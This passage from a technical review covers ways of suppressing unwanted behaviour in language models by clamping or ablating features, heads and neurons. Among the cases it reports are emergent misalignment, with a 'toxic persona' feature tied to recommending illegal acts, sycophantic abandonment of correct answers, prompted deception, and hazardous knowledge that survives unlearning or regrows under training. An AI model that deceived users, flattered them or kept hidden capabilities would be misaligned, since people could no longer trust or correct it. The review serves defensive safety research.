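This kind of opposition weakens a strong negative clamp but does not block it. Suppose each unit of a feature's activation adds 0.4 to an unwanted logit, and later components cancel half of that effect. At an activation of 5, the feature adds 2 to the logit, which the cancellation reduces to 1, so zeroing the feature lowers the logit by 1. Clamping it to −20 changes the activation by 25 units and lowers the logit by 5. If the later components respond less than proportionally to such an extreme value, as Ahmad and colleagues found when they pushed neurons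 beyond their natural range, the clamp lowers the logit even more. This may be one reason large negative clamps often work when zeroing does not.

### Nine features ablated together

Zeroing can also succeed on its own. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B tasks that it had to work out from examples in the prompt. In one task, certain words determine a label. For instance, if a list containing "produce" and "smell" has the label "find", the model should give the same label to a new list containing those two words. The researchers looked for features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of the examples, and consistently so across different sets of words, and found nine in one autoencoder.

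They zeroed all nine at that position, kept the reconstruction error, and tested only examples that the model normally gets right. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, they zeroed 20 other sets of nine features with similar activity, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. So on most examples, the reconstruction error, the other 65,000 or so features, the earlier tokens and the later layers together could not make up for the loss of these nine.

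The researchers repeated the experiment with four tasks and three types of autoencoder, which differ in how they limit the number of active features. The table shows the remaining accuracy, with the number of zeroed features in parentheses.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from an earlier sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Labeling lists of words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
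| Completing invented rules | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating words | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, always by more than in the controls, which kept between 92% and 99%. The columns differ even though the model is the same. After 25 features of the ReLU autoencoder were zeroed, the model could still label most lists, but zeroing nine TopK features made it fail on most of them. An engineer with only the ReLU autoencoder might have concluded that the model had robust backups, when zeroing better-chosen features would have removed most of the ability.

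These tasks, too, test only a single token. The effects of removing a feature also varied with the prompt. Few features moved the logits in one consistent direction when removed, and the features used in these tasks mostly had scattered effects. That makes sense for a feature that helps the model copy whatever word the prompt supplies, but it means that a clamp tested against one unwanted output may affect another differently.

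Ablating more features can even reduce the effect. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated features that mattered to both their truth detector and the model's answers, the share of flipped answers peaked at around 96 features and then declined, because the lowest-ranked features had the opposite effect. Ablation can also flip answers without making the model more honest. The prompts told the model to answer deceptively, and its answers were factually correct 40% of the time. Ablating 16 features made it less inclined to answer "True". On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not rise.

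### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Researchers have tested clamping as a fix most directly in unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The usual benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues studied a feature of Google's Gemma 2B that is active on text about evolution and natural selection. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. Neither zeroing the feature nor clamping it to −5 made a noticeable difference. The probability began to shift when the clamp was between −10 and −15, and at around −20 the model gave a particular wrong answer a probability above 99%. The feature's highest activation on text from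 the benchmark was 10.88, so the clamp that produced the wrong answer was almost twice as far from zero as that maximum, in the opposite direction.

At that strength, the clamp removes the feature and also adds a large vector pointing the opposite way. The model's confidence in the wrong answer suggests that this vector redirected the model instead of leaving it ignorant. The clamp worked for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the four options. For other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24.

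The researchers tested what the vector's direction contributed by keeping the chosen features as triggers but pushing along the directions of random features. Unlearning became much worse in Gemma 2 2B but worked as well as before in the older Gemma 2B. In Gemma 2B, the chosen features may have served mainly to detect hazardous topics, and almost any strong disturbance at that moment would have produced wrong answers.

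Clamping 10 to 20 features in Gemma 2 2B removed a significant share of the correct answers, but its side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either autoencoders or the way researchers intervene on them would have to change a great deal.

Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature only on the tokens where it was active, whatever the rest of the prompt was about. In the later paper *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) first decide whether the whole prompt concerns the hazardous topic by measuring the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If that share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, they clamp every selected feature to a large negative value on every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive.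 Otherwise they leave the model unchanged.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B on questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders, so its accuracy starts at 100%.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 29.6% | 99.3% |

A result close to guessing, with almost no loss elsewhere, is a clear success on this benchmark. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports that a conditional clamp retains harmless knowledge better than either RMU or the original clamping method. Checking the prompt first lets an engineer use a stronger clamp, because the damage falls mostly on prompts where the engineer wants the model to fail.

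Clamping a feature at run time leaves the knowledge in the weights. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the model itself. It identifies features in several layers that are more active on hazardous text than on related harmless text, then trains the model to suppress those features on the hazardous text while changing its activations on the harmless text as little as possible. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. In Gemma 2 2B, both accuracies started at 55.3%, and hazardous biology fell to 29.7% while ordinary biology fell to 54.5%. The models also wrote less well about biology. Llama's fluency score dropped from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, though RMU lowered it further, to 0.56.

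Suppressing features in several layers should make it harder for a later layer to restore what an earlier one lost. But training only requires the chosen features to become inactive, so the model could move the knowledge to other features or into the reconstruction error. It could then score low on the questions while still holding the knowledge, if the knowledge has become harder to retrieve.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses features to detect the knowledge rather than remove it. A linear detector receives three values for each feature, namely the share of generated tokens on which the feature is active, its highest activation, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens. When the detector's score passes a threshold, the system replaces the model's response with "I don't know." The researchers prove that, if the replacement leaks nothing,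 the average leakage is at most the detector's miss rate multiplied by the worst possible leakage. For example, if the detector misses 2% of hazardous cases, the system can leak on at most 2% of them.

Self-repair does not affect this method, because no later layer can restore an answer that the system has discarded. On models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the method left accuracy on the cybersecurity questions well below what any weight-editing method in the comparison achieved, and it kept general knowledge within 1% of the original. It also interfered with some harmless answers, possibly because the detector had learned the style of the hazardous examples along with their content. Like a clamp applied at run time, it offers no protection once someone has the weights.

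### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Zeroing features has worked better when the aim is to stop a classifier from relying on the wrong information. Marks and colleagues introduced a method for this called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used professional biographies and created the worst case by choosing training examples in which gender perfectly predicts profession. If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman, a classifier can score perfectly using only gender.

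The analyst examines the features that most influence the classifier, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and zeroes them. Some of the influential features were active on medical or academic terms, while others detected the word "he" or women's names. The researchers then tested the edited classifier on balanced data, where gender no longer predicts profession. *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that with a general-purpose autoencoder, the edited classifier identified the profession 88.5% of the time. Its predictions matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if gender played no part. With the specialized autoencoders, accuracy on profession was 1.7% higher.

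SHIFT relies on features being understandable. The researchers couldn't run it on neurons because they couldn't tell from a neuron's activity whether it concerned gender or profession. They had to compare SHIFT with a version that chose neurons using the balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't use.

The setting is also favorable to zeroing. The classifier is a linear one that reads the language model's activations, so there is little or no later computation to compensate for the missing features. SHIFT therefore mostly tests whether the analyst found all the features that carry the cue. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns this into an automatic score for autoencoders:

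score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

The best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained on balanced data. If accuracy is 60% for the biased classifier, 95% for the balanced one and 88% for the edited one, the score is (88 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.8.

Feature splitting can make clamping fail even without any compensation. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pooled the features of eight autoencoders and zeroed the 20 most related to gender. This did worse than the other methods in the comparison, probably because the pool contained more than 20 similar gender features and the classifier could still use the ones that remained. A method that adds autoencoders one after another did best.

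Some researchers retrain the classifier after the ablation. Retraining can help it use the legitimate features better, but it also lets the classifier learn from any gender information that the ablation missed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares classifiers with and without this retraining, using three language models, and reports accuracy for the worst-performing group as well as the average. A high average can hide poor accuracy for a group, such as male nurses, for whom the classifier still relies on gender.

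### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The best-known attempt to control a broad unwanted behavior through features is OpenAI's work on "emergent misalignment", in which training on bad answers in one field leads to misbehavior in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a feature for morally questionable characters, which they call the "toxic persona" feature. From an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test prompts had increased most after the bad training. They then steered the original GPT-4o toward each one and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

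Steering the badly trained models away from these ten features made misaligned answers rarer. Since steering toward the features caused misaligned answers, there is strong evidence that changing these features changes the behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way test to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, neither experiment sets the features to zero, and steering with a fixed vector could suppress misaligned answers that the feature did not cause.

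Several findings suggest that the misbehavior doesn't depend on any one of these features. Many of the ten concern sarcasm or fiction, and their directions are correlated but distinct. Steering toward the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering toward a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Each badly trained model had its own mixture of misbehaviors, which no single feature reproduced. An engineer who clamped the toxic persona feature and tested only for illegal advice could therefore leave a model that still makes factual errors.

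Wang and colleagues also found that some models fine-tuned on human-written data, including harmless code, gave misaligned answers while the toxic persona feature was barely active. Those models were often incoherent, and the researchers think a different process was responsible. Whatever the cause, zeroing a feature that was already barely active could not have prevented those answers.

A small amount of further training worked well on a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After training on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. But health advice suppressed the broad misbehavior better than the narrow habit that led to it. After this retraining, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

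The toxic persona feature may be more useful for detecting misalignment early than for controlling it. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature's activity had already risen substantially, although the model still showed no misalignment in tests.

### Transfer between autoencoders

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different features if their random starting points differ. If a clamp works in only one of them, its success may depend on how that autoencoder happened to divide the activations. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each feature with the one in the other autoencoder whose direction matched best, ablated the two separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. An ablation counted as carrying over if the squared difference between the two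 changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

| Setting | Pairs that carried over, of 2,560 | Features that carried over to all four other autoencoders, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller autoencoder | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

No ablation carried over when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the pairs. The agreement therefore reflects something the trained autoencoders share, but most pairs failed in two of the three settings.

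Removing either of two features with similar directions can have different effects. This was true of 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions at layer 6 of DINOv2. Two features can write the same vector but be active on different parts of an image. Feature splitting explains few of the failures, because replacing the single match with a combination of up to eight features added at most five successes. Comparing what the two features add to the residual stream, including where and how strongly each is active, correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs.

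These figures come from image models, and the rate in language models could be higher or lower. Martin-Linares and Ling looked for stable features in Gemma-2-2B by retraining an autoencoder seven times and keeping the features that contributed most to next-token prediction. Of about 65,000 features, 197 were selected after both of the last two rounds. But the researchers copied part of each selected feature into the next round and froze it, so this overlap is not evidence that independently trained autoencoders would find the same features.

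### Recovery during a response

A model can also correct itself partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and technical subjects while boosting an unrelated feature on every token it generated. In one example, they asked about calculating probabilities and boosted a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, although the boost was still on.

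The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of responses, and in 3.8% of responses its new attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families restarted in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

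The experiment boosted unrelated features, so it is not evidence that models resist ablation. The restarts depend largely on text the model has already written, so they are not an instance of the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate while the model computes a single token. When the researchers gave the off-topic beginnings to a model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison.

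Recent text also partly explains how the model stays on the subject afterward. The steered model's continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's own corrected text, and 54.5 after the corrected text itself. The on-topic passage accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from a process inside the model that counteracts the steering.

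McKenzie and colleagues then tried to disable the restarts by zeroing 26 features. They had chosen these by comparing matching question-answer pairs with shuffled ones, and about half of the features were more active when the answer was off topic. Zeroing them reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but three-quarters of the restarts occurred without them.

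## Permanently removing attention heads or neurons, and what further training restores

An engineer can permanently remove an attention head or neuron by setting its output weights to zero. A neuron's output weights are a single row or column of the MLP layer's output matrix. Later components compensate for the removal just as they do for zero ablation at run time. Permanent removal needs no code to monitor the model, but it also affects harmless prompts, whereas an engineer can limit a clamp to prompts about hazardous topics.

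Later training can also reverse the removal. A neuron with zeroed output weights still computes an activation, and training changes each output weight in proportion to that activation. Suppose the activation is 2, and the training loss would fall by 0.5 for every unit the neuron added to the residual stream. The gradient on the output weight is 2 × (−0.5) = −1, so one step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the weight from 0 to 0.01, and the neuron contributes to the stream again. Deleting the neuron from the weight matrices prevents this, but other neurons and heads can still learn to perform its function.

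### Most heads are dispensable one at a time

Researchers first removed heads to make models smaller and faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in an English-to-French translation model and in BERT, an early language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 96 heads in the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, only 8 significantly changed translation quality when removed individually, and removing 4 of those improved it. The largest drop was about half a point from a normal score of 36. Most layers in both models worked about as well with a single head, but reducing one layer of the translation model to a single head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

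Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole model in order of estimated importance. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance fell noticeably. Performance dropped sharply when more heads were removed.

If most heads can be removed individually without measurably affecting translation, removing the head that an audit flags may do little to stop an unwanted behavior. The same redundancy limits side effects by protecting the model's useful abilities, but this protection runs out as more heads are removed. An average score can also hide the loss of an ability that few test sentences require.

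The redundancy developed during training. When heads were removed from a smaller translation model after one or two passes through the training data, quality fell roughly in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass onward, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score.

### Toxic text

A head often does several jobs, so removing it can damage more than the target behavior. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) cuts individual connections instead. It treats GPT-2 small as a graph in which each head or MLP layer receives the output of every earlier component separately, which gives 11,611 connections. Cutting a connection stops one later component from receiving an earlier component's output, without cutting that output off from the others.

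To choose the cuts, they gave each connection a strength between 0 and 1 and trained these strengths, with the model's own weights fixed, to minimize

loss on ordinary text − 0.2 × loss on toxic text + a penalty for cuts

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so the formula favors cuts that make toxic text harder to predict without making ordinary text harder to predict. The toxic examples were comments from the message board 4chan. After training, the researchers rounded each strength to 0 or 1. They made the cuts at run time because a connection has no weights of its own to set to zero.

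The table shows their results for 12 cuts, 84 cuts (using mean ablation), and ordinary fine-tuning toward the same goal. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 1, and the "worst prompts" are those where the original model scored above 0.9.

| Model | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
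| 12 cuts | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 cuts | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Twelve cuts removed about a quarter of the average toxicity with almost no loss in performance. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the toxicity but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed toxic text. Li and colleagues tested on new prompts from the same sources as the training examples, so the results don't show whether the cuts reduce other kinds of abuse.

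The cuts hardly affected the model's ability to predict toxic text. Its loss on such text was 4.954 before any cuts, 5.027 with 12 cuts and 4.895 with 84. So although the edited models wrote less toxic text, they had not lost their knowledge of it.

### Memorized answers against answers in the prompt

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, a prompt said that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. Some heads in the later layers supplied the memorized answer, and others copied the answer in the prompt. Zeroing copying heads at run time raised the share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Zeroing memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

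The researchers found all these heads using questions about capitals, then tested the same heads on other kinds of facts. The table shows the share of memorized answers before and after they zeroed copying heads.

| Questions about | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 59.2% → 97.9% | 46.3% → 98.1% |
| Official languages | 42.2% → 74.4% | 18.8% → 73.7% |
| Countries | 37.2% → 50.9% | 52.9% → 76.9% |
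| Continents | 41.5% → 53.1% | 30.9% → 90.5% |

The intervention worked on every kind of question, but in GPT-2 XL it was much weaker on questions that weren't about capitals. It also caused new errors. On questions about official languages, every answer from the intact GPT-2 XL matched either its memory or the prompt, but after the ablation about 16% matched neither. Jin and colleagues did not measure the effect on the models' general abilities.

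These results are large partly because the model already has a strong alternative answer. Removing some of the support for one answer is enough to make the model switch to the other, even if later components restore part of the loss. A behavior with no strong alternative would be harder to displace.

### Sycophancy

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its output on the same question without the user's opinion and checked whether this restored the correct answer.

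This method also finds heads that retrieve whatever answer the model gives. To control for this, the researchers swapped the letters on two options, which changes the correct letter without introducing an opinion. Heads that mattered in both cases were probably retrieving answers, while heads that mattered only when there was an opinion were probably carrying the opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion reached the final token from about layer 12, and the answer formed only from layer 17 onward.

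Ablating a few of the opinion heads removed most of the sycophantic answers and barely lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B spread the opinion over more heads. The ablation probably works partly because the opinion heads come before the answer heads. Like the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, they supply a signal that later heads depend on, so removing them affects all the answer heads, including any backups.

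The researchers also tested whether the same heads mattered for other forms of sycophancy. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected after the model's first answer, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" These tests swapped one head's output at a time instead of ablating the group, so they show that a similar set of heads is involved but not that the fix would work.

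Some of the heads that made the model back down after "Are you sure?" also made it less likely to agree when the user named an answer. Removing them to stop the first form of sycophancy might therefore make the second worse.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also studies heads involved in several forms of sycophancy and reports that ablating the six most important ones together had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect of ablating each separately. The paper concludes that the heads back each other up, but backups normally make the joint effect larger than the sum. If all six heads were necessary, like the inputs of an AND gate, removing any one would have the same effect as removing all six. The joint effect would then be one-sixth of the sum, or 17%, and an engineer would need to remove only one head. Components outside the group could also be compensating when all six are missing.

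### Bias and hallucination

*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of whether removals transfer to new situations. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B how much to offer for a product and varied only the seller's name, using names that Americans associate with Black or white people. The model suggested lower prices for sellers with Black-associated names, with an average gap of 0.59 standard deviations across ten products.

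They scored heads by how strongly later tokens attended to the name, and neurons by their activations and weights. They then zeroed the heads and neurons that ranked high for Black-associated names but not for white-associated ones. The table shows the gap in offers that remained. A negative number means lower offers for Black-associated names.

| Where the researchers found the parts to remove | Heads removed | Neurons removed |
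|---|---|---|
| The same product | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.57 | −0.37 |

Removing neurons chosen from other situations left more than 60% of the bias in place, and removing heads chosen the same way left almost all of it. An engineer who tested only on the original prompts would miss this, because removing neurons appeared to eliminate the bias there. At least 98% of the answers stayed within a plausible range throughout, so general damage does not explain the improvement on the original prompts.

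The decline may exaggerate how specific the bias is to each situation. For the last two rows, Ma and colleagues removed only the parts that appeared on the list for every other product or situation, so they removed fewer parts as the test became broader. Removing equal numbers of parts in each test would distinguish poor transfer from the effect of removing fewer parts. But the lists also overlapped little, with only about 12% to 16% of the neurons selected in another situation appearing on the list for a given product.

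Selecting heads one by one can miss redundant sets, so *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, 2025) searches for combinations of heads to remove. Testing every combination on the model would take too long, so the search uses a faster model that predicts the effect of each combination. The method reduced gender bias by up to 40%.

Studies of hallucination have mostly used models that read both images and text. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) identifies heads that promote hallucination and others that resist it, then zeroes them in five models on 500 examples not used to find them. Removing the promoting heads made hallucinations rarer, removing the resisting heads made them more common, and removing both groups gave a rate in between. Removing the same number of random heads changed little, which rules out the possibility that removing just any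 heads reduces hallucination.

Suppressing attention heads can reduce hallucination but also make answers less useful. In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025), suppressing the 15% of heads in each layer that attended least to the image significantly reduced hallucination. But the models also wrote shorter answers and scored lower on F1, which penalizes both false statements and omissions. Shorter answers leave less room for error, so part of the improvement may come from omission rather than better use of the image.

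### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit

All these attempts assume that the best place to change a behavior is where the model produces it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answers correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the words that name the subject, which lowers the probability of the correct answer, then restores the normal output of a few neighboring layers and measures how much of that probability returns. They then edited the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer.

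The edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the standard choice for this editing method, the correlation between edit success and the tracing results was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The edits had an average success of more than 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tests where success varied more gave similar results. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including one that erased a fact without inserting a new one, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. Locating facts by zeroing parts of the model instead of restoring them led to the same conclusion.

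Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers supply. An edit can write a new answer into the residual stream, but an ablation only removes what a part was already writing. The finding therefore applies mainly to methods that rewrite weights, and the choice of location should matter more for ablation. It still shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited part produced the behavior.

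Wang and Veitch (2025) give a stronger example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They tried to make Alpaca-7B answer questions more truthfully. They trained classifiers on each head's output and picked the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" vector to those heads worked far better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

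The difference disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at random heads often worked as well as edits at the chosen heads, and about as well as fine-tuning across all layers. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, 5 of the edits each matched that fine-tuning. None of those five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The original comparison showed that the simple vector suited the chosen heads, but it didn't rule out controlling the behavior through other heads.

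A search over ablations has some of the same flexibility, since there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 12 of GPT-2's 11,611 connections. It may find a set that reduces toxicity even if those connections are not the main source of the toxicity. Cutting 12 connections at random would be too easy a baseline to beat. A fairer control would run the same search within a random part of the graph and check whether it works as well.

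*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) responds to Hase and colleagues by arguing that the value of locating a fact depends on what the analyst looks for. When a model completes a sentence about an athlete's sport, certain MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to select these later components. Editing those components can change the answer while leaving the fact in the stream, where the model may still retrieve it for a different kind of question.

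To test this, the researchers trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes. They edited either the lookup layers or the components chosen by their effect on the output, training only the selected components and keeping the number of trainable weights the same. All the training prompts used one format. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models edited elsewhere, by more than 40 percentage points. After edits to the components chosen by their effect on the output, a simple classifier could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

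Edits in many places may therefore work on the prompts used to make them, but fewer work when the question changes. Hase and colleagues had also tested paraphrases, but these still asked the model to complete a sentence. The lookup layers had a much smaller advantage when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in a category, such as all basketball players.

### Regrowth under further training

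Regrowth is the return of a removed behavior or piece of knowledge through later training. Unlike self-repair, it requires weight updates. Suppose a head adds 4 to an unwanted logit. When an engineer removes the head, later components immediately restore 1 through self-repair, so the logit falls by only 3. If fine-tuning then raises the logit by 2, that increase is regrowth. A test right after the removal would measure the drop of 3, which accounts for self-repair but not for any later regrowth.

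Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied relearning in three small models that they had trained to label the names of people, places and organizations. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained each model on the same task.

| DistilBERT | F1 score |
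|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 |
| After removal | 0.034 |
| After 2 more passes through the training data | 0.915 |
| After 8 more passes | 0.928 |

The ability returned in a different part of the model. Before the removal, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but afterward the largest share was two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One was originally most active on words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes it responded to "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight to both "Maltese" and "Bronze". Such neurons may need only a small change to represent the missing concept, which would help explain why it returns there. The evidence is limited, however, because in one of the models most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had taken over place names.

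The experiment by Lo and colleagues shows that a model with half its neurons removed has enough capacity left to relearn the labeling task. The speed of the recovery does not show that the model had kept hidden knowledge of place names, because the retraining used the labeling task itself, which directly teaches the missing ability, and the original model had learned that task in only three passes. An engineer is more likely to fine-tune on unrelated data, where recovery might be slower or might not happen.

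The choice of neurons also mattered less than the DistilBERT result suggests. In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking identified neurons that responded to place names, but these were not the neurons most important for the task.

Guo and colleagues used a retraining test that can distinguish surviving knowledge from new learning. They split the athletes whose sports had been edited in the model into two halves, retrained the model on the true sports of one half, and tested it on the other. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so if the model also recovers the sports of the second half, it had probably kept those facts and lost only the ability to retrieve them.

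After edits to components chosen for their effect on the output, retraining recovered up to 63% of the edited facts it left out. After edits to the lookup layers, it recovered only about 20%. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so part of the 63% may be luck. The difference also comes from a single task, and on a broader set of facts, retraining recovered almost nothing wherever the researchers had made the edit. When they had edited every athlete in a sport, the test could not distinguish recovered memory from the model learning that all the edited athletes played the same sport.

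Editing more of the model did not by itself make the change last. Guo and colleagues trained a version in which every weight could change, and retraining recovered more of the edited facts than it did when edits were confined to the lookup layers. When they instead learned which individual weights to zero, the unrestricted version zeroed a larger share of the weights in the extraction components than in the lookup layers. Training an edit on the model's output favors whatever changes the answer most easily, even when the whole model can be edited.

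Fine-tuning could also reduce the effect of removing a head or neuron without restoring the original knowledge, if self-repair increases during training as it did for one head on the indirect-object task.

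## How to judge a fix when ablation effects mislead

Regrowth takes further training, but an ablation-based fix can also be wrong from the day an engineer installs it. The usual argument for such a fix has four steps:

1. The part was active when the model misbehaved.
2. Ablating the part made the misbehavior rarer on the test prompts.
3. Therefore the part caused the misbehavior.
4. Therefore the model no longer misbehaves once the part is gone.

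Guo and colleagues prove that records of a model's ordinary runs usually aren't enough to predict what an ablation will do. The records show how the output varies only along the directions in which the activations vary on those prompts, and an ablation usually pushes the activations in some other direction as well. Two models could agree on every recorded prompt and still respond to that push in opposite ways, so no statistic computed from the records can predict the response. The researchers also tested predictions of how ablating a single feature would change the answer's probability. A gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases where the ablation had any effect. A linear fit to the features' ordinary activity was correct in only 17% to 35%. If such a fit uses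 only activity at the last token, it predicts no change for a feature that is never active there, even if the feature matters earlier in the prompt.

A drop under ablation is much better evidence that a part matters than no drop is that it doesn't, provided that the replacement value did not cause the drop by itself and that ablating comparable parts does not have the same effect. If the behavior becomes rarer while every later component is free to respond, the part made a difference on those prompts. Redundancy doesn't undermine this inference, but it does mean that a part can contribute to the behavior even when ablating it causes no drop.

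Finding a cause also doesn't guarantee a fix, because the model may have another way to produce the behavior, either already at work on other prompts or dormant until the ablation. The drop an analyst measures already includes self-repair, since later components compensate within the same run. But they may compensate more on prompts the analyst didn't try.

An analyst can therefore dismiss an important part because ablating it had little effect, or declare a behavior gone when the ablation removed only one of the mechanisms that produce it. Both errors can occur in the same audit. Suppose head A adds 3 to an unwanted token's logit, and a backup adds the same 3 whenever A is missing. Head B adds 0.8 and has no backup. The table shows the unwanted token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

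| Heads ablated | Lead on the audit's prompts | Lead on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 |
| A | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | −0.3 | 1.2 |
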